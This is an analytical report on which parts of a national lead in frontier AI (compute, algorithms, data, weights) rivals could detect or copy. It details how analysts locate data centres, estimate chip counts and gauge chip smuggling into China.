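# Which parts of a national lead in frontier AI can be hidden: compute, algorithms, data or weights

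## What a lead in AI is made of and what it means to hide it

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build them, nearly all in the United States and China, and American officials closely watch the gap between the two countries. The country that is ahead has data centres full of specialised chips, methods for using those chips well, training data, and the finished model files. These are different kinds of things, so whether the lead can stay secret depends on which part is being hidden and from whom.

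The usual list of AI's ingredients is data, algorithms and computing power. Ben Buchanan's *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, written in 2020 for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), took this list from computer science and offered it to policymakers. Its example was GPT-3, OpenAI's text generator. The company's engineers gathered almost a trillion words and filtered them down to about 540 gigabytes. They designed an algorithm with some 175 billion adjustable numbers to predict the next word, and ran it on high-performance computers for days to find useful values for those numbers.

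The triad covers the inputs to training, but anyone thinking about secrecy also has to consider the output, which is the model's weights. These are the 175 billion numbers as they were at the end of training. They are stored in an ordinary computer file, and anyone who has the file and enough chips to run it has the model.

### One model, from chips to use

DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a convenient model to follow through these stages because DeepSeek, the Chinese company that released it in spring 2026, published both its weights and a technical account, DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

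The first component is compute, meaning the specialised chips and the calculations they perform. Chips differ a good deal in speed, so analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent: the capacity of one H100, a chip made by the American company Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) gives the conversion that this research group uses. Take a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations (16-bit for chips that lack the 8-bit kind), divide it by the H100's rate, and multiply by the number of chips. For a mixed fleet with $n_i$ chips of type $i$, each with peak rate $p_i$, the capacity is

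$$C = \sum_i n_i \, \frac{p_i}{p_{\text{H100}}}.$$

Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit measures only peak speed and leaves out memory and the links between chips, so two owners with the same total can get quite different amounts of work out of it. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts the cluster that trained Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's xAI, at about 100,000 H100-equivalents.

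A lead in AI also depends on methods. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, defines an algorithmic insight as a novel technique or piece of design know-how that materially improves an AI system. Insights may concern how a model is trained, what its makers do to it afterwards, or how efficiently it runs. An insight may fit into a few spoken sentences or fill tens of thousands of lines of code. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses several. Its 1.6 trillion weights are divided into many specialised blocks, and it uses only 49 billion weights for any one piece of text. A new way of compressing its working memory makes very long documents easier to process. At a length of a million tokens (fragments of words), the model needs 27% of the calculation per token and 10% of the memory that its predecessor needed. Better methods thus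 let the same chips do more, which is the idea behind the term "effective compute".

The third component is data. DeepSeek trained the model on 33 trillion tokens of text, and then on smaller sets of high-quality examples for particular subjects. Curated data is material that someone has selected, written, graded or generated for a purpose, including practice tasks for AI agents. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count a new way of cleaning data as an insight but exclude raw datasets, so a cleaning technique belongs with methods, while the dataset it produces counts as data.

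Training brings the three together. In the first stage the model learns to predict text. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per active weight per token, which for DeepSeek-V4-Pro comes to $6 \times 49\text{ billion} \times 33\text{ trillion}$, or about $10^{25}$ operations. Epoch AI's figure for the whole of Grok 4's training is some fifty times that. (The rule also lets an outsider who knows a model's size and the quantity of its data estimate the compute behind it without having seen a single chip.)

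In the second stage, DeepSeek trained separate expert models for mathematics, coding, agent work and following instructions. It trained each expert first on worked examples, then by trial and error with a scoring system that rewarded good answers. It then merged the experts into one model by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. DeepSeek owned all the models involved, but the same technique works on a competitor's model if its answers are available.

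The end product is a weight file, on the order of a terabyte in size. Most leading American companies keep theirs on servers they control and let customers send in questions. DeepSeek instead put its file on the internet for anyone to download, which makes V4 an "open-weight" model. Running a model also takes chips, but they don't have to be the developer's. In April 2026 the US government's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), ran DeepSeek's model on Nvidia chips in the cloud (CAISI, 2026).

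### A lead is a length of time

A lead here is the time a rival would need to reach the leader's present capability. Nobody can observe that directly because it lies in the future, so analysts instead find the date when the leader first had a model as good as the rival's best today.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones on a common scale of test scores. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1, from the American company Anthropic, had reached that level 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and the other 29 days are the time since then. Meanwhile the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had reached 368. The lead proper is how long Moonshot will take to reach 368,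 which equals the backward-looking gap only if both sides keep improving at the same pace.

Even the backward measure depends heavily on who does the measuring. *DeepSeek-V4* places DeepSeek's model about 3 to 6 months behind the frontier. CAISI put the gap at 8 months, and reckoned it would be nearer 2 on the test results that DeepSeek chose to report. CAISI's method assumes that a model of ability $\theta$ solves a task of difficulty $\delta$ with probability $\sigma(\theta - \delta)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve rising from 0 to 1. It then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results. DeepSeek's model scored 460 points below OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which on CAISI's scale means that GPT-5.5 has more than ten times the odds of solving a given task.

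CAISI's figure probably deserves more weight than the developer's. The centre fixed its list of tests before it had results, and some of the tests were not public, so nobody could have prepared a model for them. Still, other estimates from about the same time land in between. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* cites a lead of roughly seven months for the United States over China, and Epoch AI finds that open-weight models have trailed closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. (That last comparison is not strictly between countries, since American companies publish weights too.)

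Part of the disagreement is about what to test. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek's model matched GPT-5.5 at 96% on one mathematics contest but fell far behind, 44% to 78%, on moving software between programming languages. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 showed a sharper split in July 2026. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), it beat the best American models in a ranking of front-end coding, the building of what users see on a website. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that it reached step 17 of 32 on average in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. A single estimate of a lead in months averages over skills in which a state is level and skills in which it is well ahead.

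### Who is looking

All the figures above are based on public evidence, such as released models, company announcements and test scores, and they date a capability from the day a company released it. Raschka notes that the laboratories may have had private models at the same level earlier. The true gap could therefore be longer or shorter than the public one, depending on what each side is holding back.

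Commercial analysts and research groups see more, because they put time and money into looking. Epoch AI combines company disclosures and press reports with its own studies of data centres. Developers rarely disclose exactly which chips they have, so the group often works from electrical capacity and spending. It simulates the uncertain quantities many times and publishes the median with a 90% range, though it concedes that the estimates involve some guesswork. Ownership complicates them further, because OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their chips from cloud companies, while much of Google's stock is not available to its own laboratory, Google DeepMind.

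A rival intelligence service can do everything the analysts do, and can also intercept messages, break into networks and recruit insiders. Public estimates therefore suggest the least that a capable rival is likely to know. How much more it knows is unclear, because it does not publish what it finds.

A state has reason to care what its rival believes, because a rival that misjudges the lead may act on the error. A government that thinks it is hopelessly behind might rush its own programme, skimp on safety testing, or consider sabotage while it still can. One that thinks it is level or comfortably ahead might pass up an agreement it would otherwise want, or fail to prepare defences. Secrecy can cause either mistake, including the one the leader least wants. How far governments would go is conjecture, but milder reactions are on record. The Council on Foreign Relations recalls that DeepSeek's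 earlier model R1 raised alarm in the United States and caused a brief fall in the stock market. According to Axios, estimates of a six-to-twelve-month lead had reassured American policymakers until Kimi K3 appeared.

### Three aims of secrecy

Keeping a lead secret can mean three things, and achieving one does not ensure the others. Hiding existence means keeping a rival from knowing that some part of the lead exists. Hiding extent means letting the rival know that it exists but not how large or good it is. Preventing copying means keeping the rival from obtaining it, whether or not the rival knows it exists.

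OpenAI's Stargate Abilene data centre in Texas is easy to detect but hard to copy. Satellite pictures show rows of cooling equipment around the buildings, but a foreign government that studies them would still need the money, power and hardware to match the site. According to Epoch AI, the data centre will need as much electricity as the city of Seattle, about $32 billion in construction and equipment, and around two years of work by a few thousand people.

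Outsiders can know that a developer has a lot of compute without knowing how much. Google DeepMind is known to have a great deal, but Epoch AI singles out its estimate for the laboratory as one of the two most uncertain among the large American developers.

A weight file presents the opposite situation to Abilene. A building looks the same from the outside whether or not its drives hold a new model, but a thief who copies the file gets the whole model and leaves the owner's copy in place. The file can also stay protected after the model is publicly known. Moonshot let customers use Kimi K3 from its release on 16 July 2026, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) announced that the weights would follow by 27 July. In between, outsiders could question the model and rank it against others, but they could not run it on their own machines.

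What a thief gains from copying also depends on the component. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a stolen weight file is useful at once, with no further research, whereas a stolen method yields nothing until the thief applies it with its own chips, data and engineers. A thief that has those can reuse the method in every later model.

Four components and three aims make twelve questions about what a rival can find out or obtain:

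| | Hiding existence | Hiding extent | Preventing copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Compute** | Does the rival know that the data centres are there? | Does it know how many chips they hold, and what the chips are doing? | Can it acquire equivalent chips? |
| **Algorithmic insight** | Does it know that someone has found a better method? | Does it know how much the method gains? | Can it learn the method, or find it independently? |
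| **Curated data** | Does it know that the data exist? | Does it know how much there is, and how good? | Can it take the data, or recover their value from a model's answers? |
| **Weights** | Does it know that an unreleased model exists? | Does it know how capable the model is? | Can it take the file? |

As Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note, access to a model's weights can reveal some of the methods used to make it, so stealing the weights in the bottom row can also expose part of the second row.

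## How outsiders find data centres and estimate their size

Outsiders have measured compute more closely than any other part of a lead. The largest public effort is Epoch AI's Frontier Data Centers Hub, a free database of big AI sites. In late November 2026 it covered 96 sites, whose computers can draw a combined 15.1 gigawatts (GW), more than New York City's peak demand. Epoch AI uses news, public records and commercially available satellite pictures, so a rival state can learn at least as much.

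### Finding a site

Outsiders learn of most sites because someone has mentioned them publicly. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists company announcements, news reports, other people's databases and social media as starting points. The New York Times, for instance, alerted the group to Amazon data centres in Mississippi. Knowing only that some were in Madison County, the analysts searched satellite images of the area until they found a large patch of freshly cleared land. The buildings on it matched an Amazon data centre they had already identified in Indiana. The group has also found sites by accident, coming across Amazon and Microsoft data centres while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus project in Ohio.

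From above, a data centre looks much like a warehouse or a factory, so Epoch AI looks for three features together. Cooling equipment sits outside the walls or on the roof, in rows of boxes with fans on top. Backup generators, usually diesel, stand in a line beside the building. A nearby substation brings in power from the grid. The details vary by country. Chinese substations, for example, are often indoors.

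In the United States, permits provide much of the information missing from the pictures. Diesel generators pollute the air, so a company needs an air-quality permit to install them. The application often gives the number of generators, their capacity, the owner and even blueprints. Companies often install enough generators to run the whole site, so their combined capacity gives a first estimate of the site's power. This works less well for the very largest sites, where backup often covers only part of the load. Permits also describe what a company plans to build, which can change.

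Satellite pictures can also be used to check developers' announcements. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* follows a site at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, whose developer, Khazna, announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. A picture from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the steelwork was only nearing completion in August.

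On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's working AI compute, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) put the share at about 15%, from 13 American sites, when the database launched a year earlier. The compute missing from the database is not necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI starts with the largest sites, mostly skips those that opened before 2024, and is still extending its coverage abroad.

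Even so, finding a data centre looks like the weakest step. One analyst, who wrote the Federation of American Scientists' report and also worked on Epoch AI's hub, thinks satellite images are good for following a known site but poorly suited to finding a new one.

### From fans to chips

Once analysts have found a site, they can learn most about its size from the cooling equipment. Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat. A modern AI rack, a cabinet a little over two metres tall, uses more than 100 kilowatts (kW), about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre. As Epoch AI explains, air conditioning cannot remove that much heat from so small a space, so liquid carries it to large machines outdoors.

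Epoch AI used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to fit a statistical model that predicts how much heat a unit can remove, based on its type, its floor area, and the number and width of its fans. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and the model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). The towers' water capacity, listed in a permit for the building, converts to almost exactly the same figure under the industry's standard formula.

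The next step is from heat to electricity. If a site has $n$ cooling units that can each remove heat at a rate $c$, then

$$P_{\text{IT}} = \frac{n \, c}{k}, \qquad P_{\text{total}} = P_{\text{IT}} \times \text{PUE}.$$

Here $P_{\text{IT}}$ is the power available to the computing equipment, and $k$ accounts for heat from other sources, such as lights and power supplies. PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is the whole site's power divided by the computing equipment's power. Unless it has better information, Epoch AI assumes a PUE of 1.2 for companies like Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others.

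Finally, the number of chips is

$$N = \frac{P_{\text{IT}}}{p \times s \times o},$$

where $p$ is the rated power of one chip, $s$ scales it up to include the rest of the server, and $o$, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, covers the remaining computing equipment. An H100 has a rating of 700 watts. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, gives 10.2 kW for a server with eight of them, which is 1,275 watts per chip. Multiplying by 1.14 brings the total to about 1,450 watts.

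The weak point in this last step is the type of chip, which nobody can see from outside. Epoch AI usually infers it from who owns the site and when it opened, assuming that chips go into service about three months after they are sold. The estimate of computing capacity depends heavily on this inference. Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, has the most power of any in the database, at 1,037 MW, and Epoch AI credits it with 818,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, has less power, at 946 MW, but a higher estimate of 1,112,000.

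### Stargate Abilene in numbers

The Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, is a good test because much of the evidence about it is public. Epoch AI had six estimates of its power, some from direct reports and others from its own models of cooling and chips. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, including cooling, and Epoch settled on 147 MW. With a PUE of 1.4, that leaves 105 MW per building for computing. The figure for the whole site in November 2026 was 824 MW, or about eight buildings at 105 MW each.

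Abilene's 824 MW could power about 570,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates the site's computing capacity at 1,019,000 H100-equivalents, which is higher because newer chips do more work per watt. The site has about 1,240 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with 690 if it used only H100s.

Epoch AI thinks its estimate of a site's computing power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure 80% of the time. For a site it put at 824 MW, that would mean a range of about 590 to 1,150 MW. Where Epoch had another figure to compare with, its cooling model's estimate was between 77% and 118% of that figure. These comparisons slightly overstate the model's accuracy, because Epoch also used them to adjust it. For the first Colossus site in Memphis, the Federation of American Scientists reports that this method gives a range of 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published figure of 300 MW.

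Some errors have been larger. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another and estimated 1.5 GW for a single building, far too much for its size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside but can still hold tens of thousands of chips, though Epoch AI expects that design to become less practical as chips are packed more tightly. Even a perfect estimate of the hardware may not reveal who is using it, because rental agreements between AI developers and cloud companies are often secret.

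### What ten megawatts can hold

Researchers who study detection often use a simpler conversion, in which 10 MW runs roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. This is a reasonable estimate, but only a rough one. At 1.3 kW per chip, the server figure above, 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, so 10 MW would run 7,700 H100s, or about 12,400 H100-equivalents at Abilene's ratio. Parshall adds cooling and allows for chips running below their rating, and gets 32 MW for 20,000 H100s, or 1.6 kW each.

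The conversion also goes out of date. If compute per watt improves 1.6 times a year, the same 10 MW will power $1.6^3 \approx 4$ times as much compute after three years, or about 40,000 H100-equivalents. That rate may be somewhat high. By Parshall's figures, the most efficient chips in Nvidia's next generation, which came roughly two years after the H100, need about half as much power per H100-equivalent. If compute per watt doubles every two years, it grows by a factor of 2.8 over three years.

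The largest sites are growing much faster than either rate. Epoch AI estimates that the leading data centres of mid-2024 had 100,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 2 had eleven times that by late November 2026, a growth rate of about 2.7 times a year. A 10 MW site holds more compute than it used to, but its compute has fallen from about 8% of the largest site's to about 1%. The measurement error, a factor of 1.4, is equivalent to about four months of growth at the largest sites.

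A site that is small by frontier standards can still matter, because better methods keep lowering the compute needed for a given capability. But a state whose lead depends on having the most compute cannot keep much of that compute in sites this small.

### How the signs fade as a site shrinks

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines the outward signs of data centres at different scales to estimate the size below which outsiders would not notice them. It starts with sites that nobody has tried to conceal.

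The industry calls a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents "hyperscale". It needs more than 100 MW, its buildings and machinery can cover tens of football fields, and all three of Epoch AI's features are usually visible.

A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 MW and fits into some 2,000 square metres, but it still needs large cooling towers or chillers. These make the site recognisable because they are very unusual on a building that small. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones.

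At 1,000 H100-equivalents, cooling equipment no longer distinguishes a data centre from ordinary buildings, because a 1 MW site can use the kind of air-cooled chillers found on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. At 100 H100-equivalents, the equipment fits in a 12-metre container, and its cooling units look like the packaged air conditioners on 43% of American commercial buildings. There are also more sites to check at these smaller sizes. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW.

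They conclude that unconcealed sites are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and that smaller ones are much harder to detect. Part of their evidence is a classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

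That sample is very small for setting a threshold. It contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the classifier could start to fail anywhere in that range. The four misses also don't prove that small sites are invisible, because a classifier that caught half of them would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the threshold is based on a single piece of open research, and that intelligence agencies may do better. The argument from cooling equipment doesn't depend on that research and is probably the better reason to expect a change somewhere around 10 MW.

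### Heat, electricity records and people

Ordinary satellite pictures show what a company has built but not whether it is switched on, which thermal images can help establish. In December 2025 the British company SatVu (2025) released a thermal picture of a large bitcoin-mining data centre in Rockdale, Texas, in which the cooling systems and substations in use stand out by their heat. Its HotSat-2 satellite, launched in March 2026, can make out details 3.5 metres across. Scher and Thiergart (2025) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that data centres may also be recognisable by their steady temperature, since chips that run and need cooling around the clock may keep the building within a narrow range all day. They doubt, however, that satellites can tell an AI data centre from any other kind.

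Electricity records can reveal much smaller sites than pictures can. Most businesses use far more power by day than by night, so their average load is only about half their peak, while AI chips in training run day and night. In a sample of 796 buildings with an average load of at least 50 kW, Parshall found only six whose average was typically above 90% of their peak.

Utilities already search for hidden loads in this way. In British Columbia, illegal cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s. The power company, BC Hydro, looked for gaps between the electricity entering each part of its network and the total on customers' meters, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%. Parshall estimates that the typical grower used 20 to 40 kW. A 10 MW data centre would use several hundred times as much.

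Koopmanschap and Barten are less hopeful about electricity data. Smelters, paper mills and bitcoin mines also draw steady power, they note, so a 10 MW load is not enough to identify an AI data centre. The two views differ mainly in what happens after someone finds such a load. Parshall imagines a government that trusts its own meters and can send an inspector to any suspicious address. A rival state cannot rely on its own meters or send inspectors, so it would have to obtain the records by espionage.

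An inspector with a power meter at the site could also learn something about how it is used. In large training runs, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls regularly. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated this pattern and detected at least 96% of training runs when the operator made no attempt to hide them, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. They have not yet tested the method on a real data centre, and it only helps with sites the inspector already knows about.

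The remaining source is people, who can reveal a site of any size. Around 3,000 workers from several organisations were on site at Abilene in July 2025, and Epoch AI says that vetting everyone on such a project is hard. Suppliers also know where they have delivered specialised equipment. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) suggests that whistleblowers could be effective even if a developer split its work among fairly small clusters, where satellites would be of little use.

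### Sites built to escape notice

All of this evidence comes from sites nobody was trying to hide. A state that wanted to hide its chips could put them underground or inside a heavy-industry complex, generate its own electricity, or divide the chips among many small sites. Epoch AI's database and Clymer's sample contain no known cases of this, so they cannot show how often concealment would succeed.

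Hiding a large data centre at an industrial site may be difficult because few sites use enough power. Parshall assumes that a data centre would stand out if it made up more than a fifth of its host's electricity load, and finds only about fifty industrial sites in the United States that could hide 20,000 H100s. These are sites such as refineries, steel mills and chemical plants, which companies and regulators document heavily, so a rival could draw up the same list and watch them. China presumably has more such sites because its heavy industry is larger.

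Putting a data centre underground hides the building, but it must still release heat, and workers must still enter and leave. Intelligence agencies already have ways to detect underground construction, though Koopmanschap and Barten regard ground sensors as a way to confirm a suspicion, since someone has to place them nearby. A private power supply keeps a site out of the utility's records, but it requires a power station, which outsiders may see. At the first Colossus site, aerial photographs from the spring of 2025 showed 35 gas turbines where xAI had permission for 15.

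*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) considers whether a state could train a model on 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. It finds that power and cooling would be manageable but maintenance would be a severe problem. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, and many common repairs need someone to handle the equipment. Satellites would probably not detect the heat from a finished site in open water, but they would have a much better chance of detecting its construction, which would need specialised shipyards and some of the world's roughly 60 cable-laying ships. Teague and colleagues think a state would be more likely to choose an underground site or a disguised industrial building, and that the disguised building would be the easier of the two.

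The remaining option is to spread training across many small sites. Training normally keeps its chips close together because they exchange so much data, but newer methods let separate groups of chips work independently and combine their results occasionally. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, developed at Google. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), Google used it to train a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States over ordinary internet links, and the model did as well on standard tests as one trained in a single data centre.

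Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, calculates that much larger dispersed training runs are feasible, though they become less efficient as the number of sites grows. He extrapolates from published runs of this kind, the largest of which used about $5 \times 10^{23}$ operations, a thousandth of Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4.

Dispersal also gives a project more ways to fail, since every site needs people to install and maintain it, and any of them might talk. Inspectors would need to find only one site to learn that something was going on. If $k$ of $N$ possible locations are in use, the chance that $m$ random inspections miss them all is about

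$$\left(1 - \frac{k}{N}\right)^m.$$

In one of Parshall's cases, 131 of about 235,000 possible locations are in use. Some 5,300 inspections over two years would reduce the chance of missing all of them to 5%. For comparison, the American workplace-safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year. But this, too, assumes a right to inspect. Without a treaty, a rival would have to rely on informants, intercepted messages and purchasing records.

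Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can confidently rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think a site at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. They add that they have not studied concealment in depth and that how much it could achieve is very uncertain. Rahman writes that frontier-scale data centres cannot be hidden. The two positions are closer than they sound, because frontier data centres have grown. A site of 100,000 H100-equivalents would have been among the largest in the world in mid-2024, and xAI trained Grok 4 on a cluster of about that size. Colossus 2 is now eleven times that size, and hiding it would require concealing nearly a gigawatt of cooling equipment.

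## How many chips could be missing from the count, and what the rest are used for

Analysts can also measure compute by counting chips instead of looking for buildings. They estimate the total output of the few factories that can make advanced chips, then subtract the chips they can trace to an owner. An unknown project's chips would probably be among the rest.

This works because so few companies are involved. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. They argue that a secret factory for frontier AI chips is not feasible today because it would have to be too large and complex. A covert project therefore has to get its chips from production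 that outsiders can estimate.

China is a partial exception, because it makes some of its own chips. Its output is small so far. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei, China's main chip designer, will produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. But outsiders have less information about China's chips. A Federal Reserve note on AI infrastructure (2026) treats its figures for Chinese computing as a lower bound, partly because information about it is so opaque.

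### From sales to owners

The first step is to estimate the total number of chips. *Data on AI Chip Sales* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) covers the main chips of five designers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. The factories' production records are not available, so its figures come mostly from the designers' reported revenue and estimates of average prices.

The second step is to divide the total among owners. Nvidia has told investors that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue, and financial analysts have estimated how that half divides among them. Epoch AI then checks the shares against each company's capital spending. For example, analysts had put Meta's share at about 11%, but this would have meant that Nvidia chips took up a shrinking part of Meta's budget in 2025, during a building boom, so Epoch AI raised the share to about 13%.

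Some owners disclose enough to check the assumed power per chip directly. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, reported its chip count and power capacity for 2024. Its capacity grew by 1,472 watts for each chip it added that year, close to the 1,450 watts per H100 assumed in the method for estimating data centres from their cooling.

By the end of 2025, the five designers had sold about 20.2 million H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten, who take their totals from Epoch AI, call these "chips", but the figures match Epoch AI's estimates of computing capacity, and the number of physical chips is different. About 15.7 million belonged to named companies. Five American giants (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) held 71% of the total, or about 14.3 million, while CoreWeave had roughly 850,000 and xAI 550,000. If $T$ is the total and $O_j$ is the amount traced to company $j$,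 the remainder is

$$U = T - \sum_j O_j = 20.2 - 15.7 = 4.5 \text{ million}.$$

Of this, 1.12 million went to Chinese customers, whom Epoch AI counts as a group, and 3.36 million to everyone else.

Most of that 3.36 million is probably not hidden. Epoch AI thinks smaller cloud companies, of which there are at least dozens, may own most of it. Some belongs to national projects in countries such as Canada, France and the United Kingdom, and Tesla says it has 120,000 H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. Some of these could be at hidden sites, but they may also belong to companies that nobody has asked about their chips.

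The remainder is also sensitive to small errors, because it is the difference between two large estimates. In April 2026, Epoch AI (2026) found that it had not subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips properly, which had inflated the "Other" category by about 1 million H100-equivalents. The shares themselves are also uncertain. The unlisted owners hold roughly a quarter of all Nvidia compute, so if the largest customers' share were wrong by five percentage points, the remainder would change by about 0.7 million H100-equivalents. An error of that size could hide a covert project with several hundred thousand H100-equivalents.

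Some chips can also appear to be missing because they have been sold but not yet put to use. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, an essay from Epoch AI's newsletter, assumes a gap of three months between a chip's sale and its first use. On that assumption, only about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running. Comparing sales with working data centres would therefore leave about 4 million unaccounted for, even if nobody had hidden any.

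These totals are almost a year old. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power sold each quarter has been growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year, and Google's chip supplier Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. If the cumulative total has grown at the same rate, it will be around 50 million by the end of 2026, and a 5% error would be 2.5 million.

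### Counting smuggled chips

Chips can also go missing after they are sold. The best-documented destination is China, because the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips there since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world total. China bought legally or made another 1.12 million, so smuggled chips would be a little over a third of its compute.

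The study estimates the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways. Each chip has to leave the legal supply chain and then reach a buyer in China, so one estimate counts diversions and the other counts sales on the Chinese grey market.

To estimate diversion, Epoch AI added up cases from indictments and investigative journalism, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up nearly 90% of this. In the larger one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers, though the indictment explicitly places only $510 million of them in China. In the other, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, leaving about 50,000 unaccounted for.

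Neither case is settled. The US Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its export blacklist in November 2026, but Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the official rule cites only a "significant risk" of diversion, not actual diversion.

Epoch AI therefore discounts the allegations for cases that are false or exaggerated, and then scales them up for smuggling that nobody has noticed. In simplified form,

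$$N = \frac{r \sum_i a_i q_i}{d},$$

where $a_i$ is the compute alleged in case $i$, $q_i$ is the share of it that reached China, $r$ allows for inaccurate reporting in general, and $d$ is the detection rate, the fraction of all smuggled compute that has come to light. None of these quantities is certain, so the model draws random values for each of them many times and looks at the spread of the results. The diversion estimate has a median of about 530,000 and a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

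Most of that range comes from uncertainty about the detection rate. Epoch AI's central value is 25%, with a 90% range of 10% to 80% (a note to the study gives the top as 60%). At a 25% detection rate, the median of 530,000 smuggled H100-equivalents implies that about 130,000 are left after the discounts. The same evidence would imply 1.3 million smuggled at a 10% rate and about 160,000 at 80%.

Nobody has measured the detection rate for smuggled chips. Epoch AI bases its assumed rate partly on other offences, citing 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. It argues that the rate for chips should be higher than for some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier deals. That is plausible, but it is still an analogy, and the median estimate depends directly on it.

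The resale estimate avoids this problem but has others. It multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have restricted chips. The model uses a range of 38 to 150 sellers for that year, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It also assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, and scales up the result to include the rest. The median estimate is about 700,000, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

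The final figure is a weighted average of random draws from the two models, with more weight on the diversion model. Averaging narrows the interval because a high draw from one model is often averaged with a low draw from the other. The narrower interval is reasonable if the two models' errors are independent, but both models rely heavily on investigative journalism and share some of the same cases. The true uncertainty range is therefore probably somewhat wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

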